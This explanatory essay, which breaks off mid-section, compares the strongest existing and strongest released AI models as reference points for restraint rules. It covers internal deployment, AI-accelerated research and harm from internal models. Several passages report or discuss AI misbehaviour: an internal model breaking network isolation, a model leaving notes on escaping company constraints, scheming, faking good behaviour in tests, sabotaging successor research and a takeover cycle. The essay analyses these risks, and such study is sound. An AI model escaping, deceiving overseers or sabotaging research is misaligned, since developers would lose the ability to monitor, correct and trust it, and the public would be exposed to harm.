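# Which AI model marks the frontier for risk: the strongest in existence or the strongest released

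## What the strongest existing model and the strongest released model are

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the level that the most capable AI models have reached. Researchers, companies and lawmakers usually use the word without saying whether they count models that only a developer's own staff can use. The two readings differ whenever a company has built a model but not released it, which is usual at the leading companies by late 2026. The difference matters for risk because some developers and critics hold that a safety-minded company should not push the frontier, or should do so only under certain conditions, and applying such a rule requires knowing which frontier it refers to.

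Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, is an example with known dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review (a check for behaviour that its developers did not intend) before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got that version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and decided against general release. It gave access to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

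For six weeks, a model that Anthropic calls substantially beyond anything it had trained before was in use inside one company, while the public had its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting every model dates the advance to February or earlier, while counting only models the public can use means there was no advance even in April.

### From training to open weights

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining), then trains it to act as an assistant (post-training), saving snapshots along the way. Internal deployment comes next, often while training continues. The model Anthropic's staff received in February, for example, was an early version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Risk Reporting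 for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes a company's staff using a public model with fewer safety filters or more permissions than customers get.

This stage lasts weeks or months and is valuable to the company. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, in which he wrote that the model GPT-6 Astra was probably the firm's biggest competitive advantage "while it wasn't generally available".

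After internal deployment, a developer may give selected outside organisations limited access, as Anthropic did in April. General release makes the model available to the public through a product such as a chat application, or through an API, which lets programmers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Once people have stored copies of the weights, the developer cannot withdraw access as it could by shutting off an API.

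No model has to pass through all of these stages. Some go straight from internal testing to public release, and Delaney and colleagues point out that some may never leave the company.

### Restraint conditions and the two views

A restraint condition is a rule under which a developer holds back from training, using or releasing a model. Developers held back in all three ways in 2026, at least for a while. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, had not required this. The 24-hour review was a brief hold on internal use. *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model had broken through its network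 isolation.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for a more lasting approach. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of model strength on which the industry could base safety standards. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his condition that developers commit to common limits and stay below them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

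People who accept that restraint is sometimes right disagree about which model should guide it. Some focus on the strongest existing model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that internal models are the first to acquire dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and bioweapon design, that they increasingly help to build their own successors, and that theft or misbehaviour can do harm before any launch. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Others focus on the strongest released model, because release makes a capability available to every user, including hostile ones, and gives competitors a tool they can use to catch up. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for a reason of this kind. Mills reports that in November 2026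 people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and deploy them only internally, a proposal that assumes release is the more dangerous step. Others among her sources want the companies to stop training new models, which assumes that a model's existence is dangerous enough to justify restraint.

### The two frontiers defined

Let M(t) be the set of all models that exist at time t, wherever they are and whoever may use them. Let P(t) be the models among them that the general public can use, through a product, an API or open weights. And let c(m) be the capability of model m on some agreed scale. Then:

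E(t) = the highest value of c(m) among all models in M(t)

R(t) = the highest value of c(m) among all models in P(t)

The strongest existing model is the one that scores E(t), and the strongest released model is the one that scores R(t). Every released model also exists, so P(t) is a subset of M(t), and R(t) can never exceed E(t). The two are equal when the best model in the world is available to the public. The difference E(t) − R(t) is the internal-public gap. It can also be expressed in months, as the time R will take to reach E's current level, but that number can't be known until R gets there.

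E and R are both maxima over all developers, so a company can train its best model yet without raising E if a competitor already has a stronger one. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its sibling Claude Fable 5 that Mythos 5 "advances our capability frontier", referring to Anthropic's own models. The company contrasts Mythos 5 with its two previous models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which did not advance that frontier because Mythos Preview was already stronger. Models like those two can raise R but not E.

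E and R also change at different times. E rises when training produces a new best model, and R rises when a developer opens access to one. R can fall if a developer withdraws its leading API model, but an open-weight model keeps R from falling below that model's level as long as copies circulate.

The identity of the strongest released model is close to a matter of public record. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the month's launches with dates and prices: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The strongest existing model is much harder to identify. More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, but these people are unnamed and the claim comes without scores.

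*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, takes a firmer look but covers only one company. Anthropic let METR share METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that full disclosure would be commercially costly and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that METR's work is now harder for outsiders to check. Since each company guards its results in this way, there may well be no single person who knows the value of E on a given day.

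### What "strongest" measures

The definitions treat capability, c(m), as a single number, but models can rank differently on different tests. In a comparison that Anthropic published and TecAdmin relays, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 69.9% to 62.3% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering. On AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Unless one model wins every test, someone has to decide how much each test counts to say which model is strongest.

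The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses statistics to weight benchmarks. Epoch pools scores from many benchmarks and jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so two models can be compared on one scale even if they never took the same test. Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI, which it also uses to score models it has not released.

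METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a skilled human would need to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that METR had measured GPT-5, which OpenAI had just launched, at around two hours of software engineering work.

Choosing another measure can shift the frontier by years. Pachocki favours perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, with lower values being better. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's published internal figures, although almost three years separate them. His explanation is that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason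 in steps before they answer. Perplexity doesn't capture either kind of progress. Pachocki acknowledges this about reasoning in his list of the measure's weaknesses, which also includes the fact that developers use different test data. Judged by perplexity, OpenAI's best model hardly improved over that period, apart from GPT-4.5, while anyone who used the models for practical work would have said that it improved a great deal. The same figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further step to OpenAI's next internal model, so E is above R on this measure too.

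Even with the measure fixed, the trend depends on which models are included. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 rises from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times when the newest internal models are added. That change is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives as 1.5 to 2.8, includes the lower one. Mowshowitz's better argument is about the shape of the curve. He thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after it, a reading that the public models alone would allow.

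### Which act, and measured against which model

The rule "Do not push the frontier" could restrict training, internal use or release. Its reference point, the model a developer compares its own against, could be the strongest in existence or the strongest released. Combining these options gives six possible versions of the rule.

If E includes every existing model, a rule against using or releasing anything stronger than E would never apply to a model that a company has already trained, because that model is itself one of the existing models. Excluding only the model in question isn't enough, because a company could train a very strong model, withhold it, and cite it as grounds for releasing its second best. For the rule to work, E has to exclude all of the developer's own unreleased models, as it does in the table.

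| Restrained act | Reference point E (strongest existing model) | Reference point R (strongest released model) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer may not train a model stronger than any other in existence, competitors' secret models included. | The developer may not train a model stronger than the best one the public can use. |
| Internal use | The developer may train such a model, but its staff may not put to work one stronger than any other in existence. | The developer may train such a model, but its staff may not put to work one stronger than the best public model. |
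| Release | Training and internal use are free. The developer may not give the public a model stronger than any other in existence. | Training and internal use are free. The developer may not give the public a model stronger than the best one it already has. |

Suppose the best public model scores 100 on some index and a competitor holds an unreleased model that scores 120. A developer is considering two designs, one expected to score 110 and the other 130. All three rules in the E column let the developer train, use and sell the 110 model, even though the sale would raise the public frontier by ten points. Each rule in the R column blocks that model, either before training, before staff use it, or before the sale. All six rules block the 130 model, but at different stages. Under either release rule, the company may build it and use it for its own research indefinitely.

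For each act, the rule in the R column is at least as strict as the one in the E column, because R never exceeds E. For each reference point, the rule on training is the strictest, because a model must be trained before anyone can use or release it. The strictest of the six is therefore a rule on training that uses R, and the mildest is a rule on release that uses E. The rules in between can't all be ranked by strictness. A training rule that uses E lets the developer release the 110 model but forbids it to build the 130 model. A release rule that uses R lets the developer build both models but forbids it to release either. Which of these two rules is more cautious depends on where the danger lies, and the two camps disagree about that.

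Rules on training are also hard to apply because a developer can't be certain what a model can do until it exists, and so has to rely on a forecast. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggest that a company can sometimes predict a model's capabilities, but those signs appeared when training was already under way.

A restraint condition need not refer to either model. Pachocki's limits would apply at a fixed level of perplexity and other measurements, whoever was ahead. In the holds of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were reacting to what their own models could do or had done, not comparing themselves with competitors.

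### Borderline cases

Limited access to partners is the simplest of the doubtful cases. Mythos Preview raised E no later than 24 February, unless another company already had a stronger model. The announcement on 7 April raised neither E nor R, because the model already existed and only a few selected partners, not the general public, were given access. However, the *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, counts supply to private customers as external deployment, along with public release.

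The distinction between released and unreleased models has also become less clear. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 version, through verification programmes that Anthropic says it has recently expanded. TecAdmin adds that Claude Enterprise customers can access it through a security product. A workable test of release is whether anyone who pays can use the model without the developer first approving them. Mythos 5.2 does not pass that test, so it does not change R, although a programme that approved nearly every applicant would effectively be a general release.

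Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together on 9 June 2026, are a harder case because they are two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone with added classifiers. These programs check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on this one's outputs), and work on frontier AI development. When a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's own applications, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers aren't triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they are.

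Anthropic says the underlying model raised the company's own frontier, so it raised E if no competitor was ahead. Its effect on R depends on the subject. In ordinary coding, the public got roughly the full strength of Mythos 5 that day, so R rose to that level if no public model was already better. In cybersecurity, the public got little beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered. That limit depends on a filter between the public interface and Mythos 5, and filters can fail. Anthropic calls its cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible", and anyone who does break them can use Mythos 5 without that limit.

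For some risks the filter hardly matters. In its assessment of harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour, as opposed to misuse by a customer, Anthropic added two pathways because Fable 5 was on general release: the model might undermine research inside other well-resourced AI developers, or decisions inside major governments. It is reasonable to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two models when assessing misuse, but they are much closer to one when assessing misalignment, and there R rose with the release of Fable 5. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with a pair that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and the November pair follows the same pattern.

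Developers also keep versions without refusals for testing. Anthropic calls its own "helpful only", and used one to measure what Mythos 5 could contribute to making chemical and biological weapons, because refusals would hide much of what the model is able to do. Such a version does not change R. Whether it raises E depends on what capability means. Anthropic did not compare the helpful-only version directly with the final Mythos 5, but expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. On that expectation, the helpful-only version adds nothing to E if capability means underlying ability. If capability means what a user can actually obtain, the helpful-only version is the stronger model in the subjects that worry people most. Delaney and colleagues lean towards this second reading when they warn that helpful-only variants substantially increase the potential for misuse by insiders.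 On that reading, even a company that releases its best model the day it is finished would still have a stronger unreleased one.

If a company trains a model stronger than any other and never uses it, E rises and R does not change. An unused model poses less risk than one in use, but a measure of risk should still count it, because thieves could steal the weights and run them without the developer's safeguards. Models are also rarely left entirely unused. A developer has to run a model to train it by trial and error and to test it, which is why OpenAI's pause in September covered evaluation as well as training. METR's review of Anthropic found a model that was at least never released, which The Indian Express says dates from 2022 and has the code name "Unreleased 2022". If it was the strongest in the world at the time, it raised E that year, and hardly anyone outside the company could have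 known. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so it now affects neither E nor R.

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. Delaney and colleagues cite the company where they write that some models may never reach the public. If it trains the strongest model in the world, E will rise while R stays the same, perhaps for years, and outsiders will not learn of it from a launch or price list. If its models trail those of its competitors, neither E nor R will change because of them. A condition restricting training would constrain such a company from the start, if anyone could check compliance, whereas one restricting release would have no effect until the company was ready to release its first product.

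## How unreleased models speed up AI research

The main argument for treating the strongest existing model as the frontier is that a rule that applies only at release comes too late. According to this argument, a developer uses its best model for its own research before anyone outside can use it, and that work produces a successor sooner, or a better one. The developer therefore determines much of what later models can do, and perhaps what goals they have, before it releases anything.

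CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. Few people dispute this, and Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* confirms it for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's other frontier models.

Anthropic intends to keep at least one model, "Model 2", internal. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which reviews the company's August risk report, Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index. He equates that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scores 62.8% and Mythos 5 scores 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for research. If he is right, a general index understates the research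 ability of the models that matter most to this argument.

### Goals that pass from one model to the next

In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland makes a version of the argument that is more about goals than speed. He describes a cycle in which a company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new one to the public. If the new AI has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats. By takeover he means either an AI pursuing a goal that no human has or an AI acting for one person or a small group.

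In this story the catastrophe follows a release, but Lifland thinks intervening at that point is too late, because the system that automated the research has already determined its successor's goals. He also doubts that anyone could keep a dangerous successor from the public. It might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Pressure from competitors might make it too hard to hold back, or it might escape, or its weights might be stolen.

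This applies more to systems that control more of the research. A model that chooses the training data, writes the tests and decides which results to trust has many ways to shape its successor's goals, even without deliberate sabotage, whereas a model that writes code to a human's specification has few. Lifland is describing a system that holds "the keys to fully automate AI R&D", which no company claims to have.

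His preferred remedy complicates the case for using the strongest existing model as the reference point. He would have companies publicly release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it in their own research. This rule restricts internal use, but its reference point is the strongest released model. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about internal danger and still measure risk against the strongest released model. His argument supports restraining training or internal use whichever model is the reference point.

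### The steps of the feedback loop

A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs code to test it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers can now give Claude an underspecified problem and let the model decide how to solve it.

The next step is to run experiments, usually on small models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Faster code lets a company run more experiments on the same computers. But much research lacks the fixed goal and clear score of this exercise.

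Models also supply training data, and Anthropic's February report lists data generation among the main internal uses of Opus 4.6. They check work too. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Finally, researchers put the ideas that worked into a large training run, which produces a stronger model for staff to use in the next round of research.

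People still make most of the decisions between these steps. To test whether models could help, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The result shows improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred.

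A more ambitious trial gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap between the two models in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had chosen the problem and this measure of success, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

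### A worked example

Suppose that internal use of an unreleased model multiplies the speed of research by s for m months. The developer then makes s × m months' worth of ordinary progress in m months, so it gains:

(s − 1) × m months

With s = 1.3 and m = 4, the gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months. If models ordinarily improve by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 1.25 points a month, this gain equals 1.5 points. With s = 2, the gain would be four months, or five points.

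The value of s should be measured against the best public model, because a developer that could not use its unreleased model would still have the public one. If the public model already makes research 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the unreleased model makes it 1.3 times as fast, then s is 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08. The gain from four months of exclusive use falls to a third of a month. Estimates that compare AI with no AI, as most company surveys do, therefore overstate what an unreleased model adds.

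The formula also ignores bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers and AI makes the other half four times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its former time, so s is 1.6, and no further speedup of that other half could raise s above 2.

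Faster research also doesn't supply more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. If the two effects multiply, algorithms account for a little over 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Applying s = 1.3 only to that part reduces the gain from 1.2 months to about half a month.

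Compounding, by contrast, can increase the time gained, because the months saved bring the next model forward, and that model may speed up research more than the last. If s were 1.3, then 1.5, then 1.8 over three successive four-month periods, the developer would gain 6.4 months in a year. These values are invented, and whether similar values are realistic depends on whether models get better at research faster than research gets harder.

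### What the companies have measured

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

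The company also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing around 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for what it calls serial labour acceleration, which is roughly how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to have the same effect. This figure covers only labour, so overall progress would speed up less wherever compute is the constraint.

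In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades work on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it does most of the work while a person gives a broad instruction and oversees it. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above.

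Anthropic based these grades on Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't inspect. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If Claude leads on tasks that weren't slowing research, the index rises but the next model arrives no sooner. No later edition seems to have appeared by mid-October, when EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August grades. The article also reported investor Ben Horowitz's view that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet.

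OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures only running time, and an agent may achieve a great deal or nothing in eight hours.

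OpenAI's other figures show how much people still do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown considerably, so agents may not be the reason.

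These all measure activity, but the argument depends on evidence that AI is making models improve faster, and the findings on that are more modest. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, a level that matters under its safety policy. The higher estimate of the company's recent speed-up, about 1.9 times the earlier rate, is too uncertain to settle whether progress has doubled, and it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staff.

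In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

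Its most relevant criticism here is that Anthropic's case didn't account for substantial acceleration *before* full automation. A developer can gain months on everyone else while people still choose the problems and review the code. A safety case that shows only that a model can't replace researchers doesn't rule this out.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If the loop grows strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or more chips. Economists led by Cunningham of METR call this self-sustaining acceleration. They distinguish it from full automation of research, which isn't sufficient for it because fully automated research can still slow down if new ideas become harder to find.

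Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × u × k > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The variable u is the proportional increase in effective research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

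Cunningham and colleagues assume that both growth rates in r are a tripling each year, so r = 1. Studies of how capability rises with compute put k at about 6.5, so the condition holds if u exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate u at about 9%, based on what engineers have reported about their productivity since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 6.5 by 9% gives about 0.6, which means that an improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement about 60% as large, and the effect dies away unless the company adds people or compute.

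The economists themselves call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it is fragile. One study in their survey puts algorithmic progress at 10 times a year, not 3. With everything else unchanged, that raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. However, research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists also see ample evidence that u has been rising. Their result is better read as "probably not yet" than as a reason to think the loop is safely weak.

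Several bottlenecks could keep u low. People may still be needed to judge which ideas are promising, and experiments need a great deal of computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If ideas are of little use without many experiments to test them, a shortage of chips will soon limit what better models can contribute. Attempts to measure how far ideas and experiments can substitute for each other have been inconclusive.

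An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If AI improves only one component of training, the others eventually limit progress. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. Models might also get better quickly at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while advancing slowly elsewhere. Model 2 fits that pattern on a small scale, with a large lead in research and a small lead on the general index. In such a case, the strongest internal model would be a poor guide to dangers outside AI research, such as help with biological weapons.

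Outsiders may not be able to tell when the loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one new one. In the paper's model, improvements can begin to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without amplification. A developer that watches only its models' scores could therefore miss the change or think it has happened when it hasn't.

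Growth also depends on generation time, which is how long each round of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this as a neglected influence. It finds that growth towards infinite capability in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Using a model internally keeps generation time short, because researchers can start on its successor without waiting for a launch. A rule that made them wait for public release would lengthen it.

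The case for basing restraint on the strongest existing model doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, since a lead of a few months could matter if it comes at a dangerous level of capability. A self-sustaining loop would raise the stakes. With a product of 0.6, internal use adds to progress that comes mostly from compute and people, but above 1, a few months of exclusive use could put a developer far beyond what outsiders have seen.

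### Released models, compute and secrecy

Public models also speed up AI research, and they do so at many developers at once. Lifland considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because competitors can use a released model to automate their own research or train on its outputs, which shortens timelines and narrows the leader's margin. He guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback. On the definitions used here, help for trailing developers doesn't raise the level of the strongest existing model until one of them overtakes the leader, but it does increase the number of developers close behind.

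Releasing a model also helps the leading company fund its next one. Cunningham and colleagues include a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys chips and data for the next model. They consider it self-evident that this loop is already running inside AI companies. A rule on release would interrupt the loop, so it can affect the next generation of models even though it applies only after the current one is built. The effect may be weak for now, because investors still finance most of the companies' spending and might keep paying for models that nobody outside the companies can use.

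Todd judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd also suggests that one striking recent result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. If compute drives most progress, stopping staff from using an unreleased model would slow its successor only a little, and slowing it further would require limits on training itself.

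OpenAI's August restrictions offer rough evidence that limiting only the strongest model redirects research more than it stops it. After early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to models without the new restrictions. The figures cover a single week of training and experiments on the models, not the models' use as research assistants.

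AI can speed up safety research too, and OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could help align its successors. But according to Mint, only about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. For the part of that research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. These shares don't show how productive each kind of research is, but they make it hard to assume that safety research will keep pace by default.

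Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose conduct a restraint condition would govern. Even METR, which had access inside Anthropic in October, could not publish most of what it found informative. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures that would make the argument easier to test: benchmark scores for internal models, the share of a company's internal AI use that goes to them, how long they run without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public would get summaries, while regulators or trusted outside reviewers would get the sensitive details. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to its own staff's (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its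 research and development*). They could check how an unreleased model is changing the pace of research while it is in use, which outsiders cannot do from a launch announcement.

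## Direct harm from models used inside a company

A model that never leaves the company can do harm directly, as well as through the later models it helps produce. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists three ways: the model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, an employee misuses it, or someone steals its weights. METR argues that testing models for safety only before public release is too late for a technology that can hurt outsiders during development, though it suits products like cars, which mainly endanger their buyers. It compares advanced AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses them.

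Delaney and colleagues analyse misbehaving models and malicious insiders in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills to do harm, including the skill to do it unnoticed. Motive is an inclination to do it. Opportunity depends on access and on gaps in monitoring. Serious harm requires all three, so a company can argue that internal use is safe by showing that one is missing.

Under one proposed standard, a company should show that internal use adds no meaningful risk to what publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. It does not have to show that the risk is zero. The strongest released model is therefore part of the baseline, even when the question is whether an unreleased model is safe to use internally.

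### A model that acts against its developer's wishes

The means are mostly skill in software and cybersecurity, along with the ability to tell a test from real use. Stix and colleagues write that a motive could arise if training rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, or if a model behaves well in training but differently in situations that training didn't cover. They also discuss instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that almost any long and difficult task is easier with more resources and no risk of a shutdown, so a model might resist oversight without any hostility. They worry most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues such goals while appearing to cooperate. When they wrote in April 2025, researchers had seen only incompetent forms of scheming in controlled settings.

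The biggest effect of internal use is on a model's opportunity to cause harm. A model used by its own developer may be able to read the company's code, run experiments on its chips, and change the software that trains or monitors the next model. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which permissions companies grant. But a model can't do research on its own without many of them, so a company that withholds them loses part of the benefit of using the model internally.

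Safeguards may be weaker too. A developer can use a model internally before adding the restrictions that customers get. Those restrictions often make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to want fewer of them. A company's reputation also depends less on tools its customers never see. The outside testers and auditors who examine a public launch may never examine a model that stays internal.

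Some of the possible harm would be hard to detect. If a model sabotaged work on its successor, researchers might mistake the damage for a genuine result, because they don't know the right answer beforehand. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* relays a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

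Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model is safe because it lacks skill to fail first, since models' skills improve. Arguments based on access controls last longer if the company keeps testing those controls with attacks. In the long run, they expect safety to depend mainly on the model's motives, which are the hardest of the three to measure because a model may fake good behaviour.

### Misuse by staff

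A malicious employee could use a company's internal model to do more harm than their own skills allow. If that model is hardly better than what anyone can buy, the employee gains little from access to it. The risk therefore depends on how far the internal model is ahead of the public ones, and on whether the employee can use a helpful-only version.

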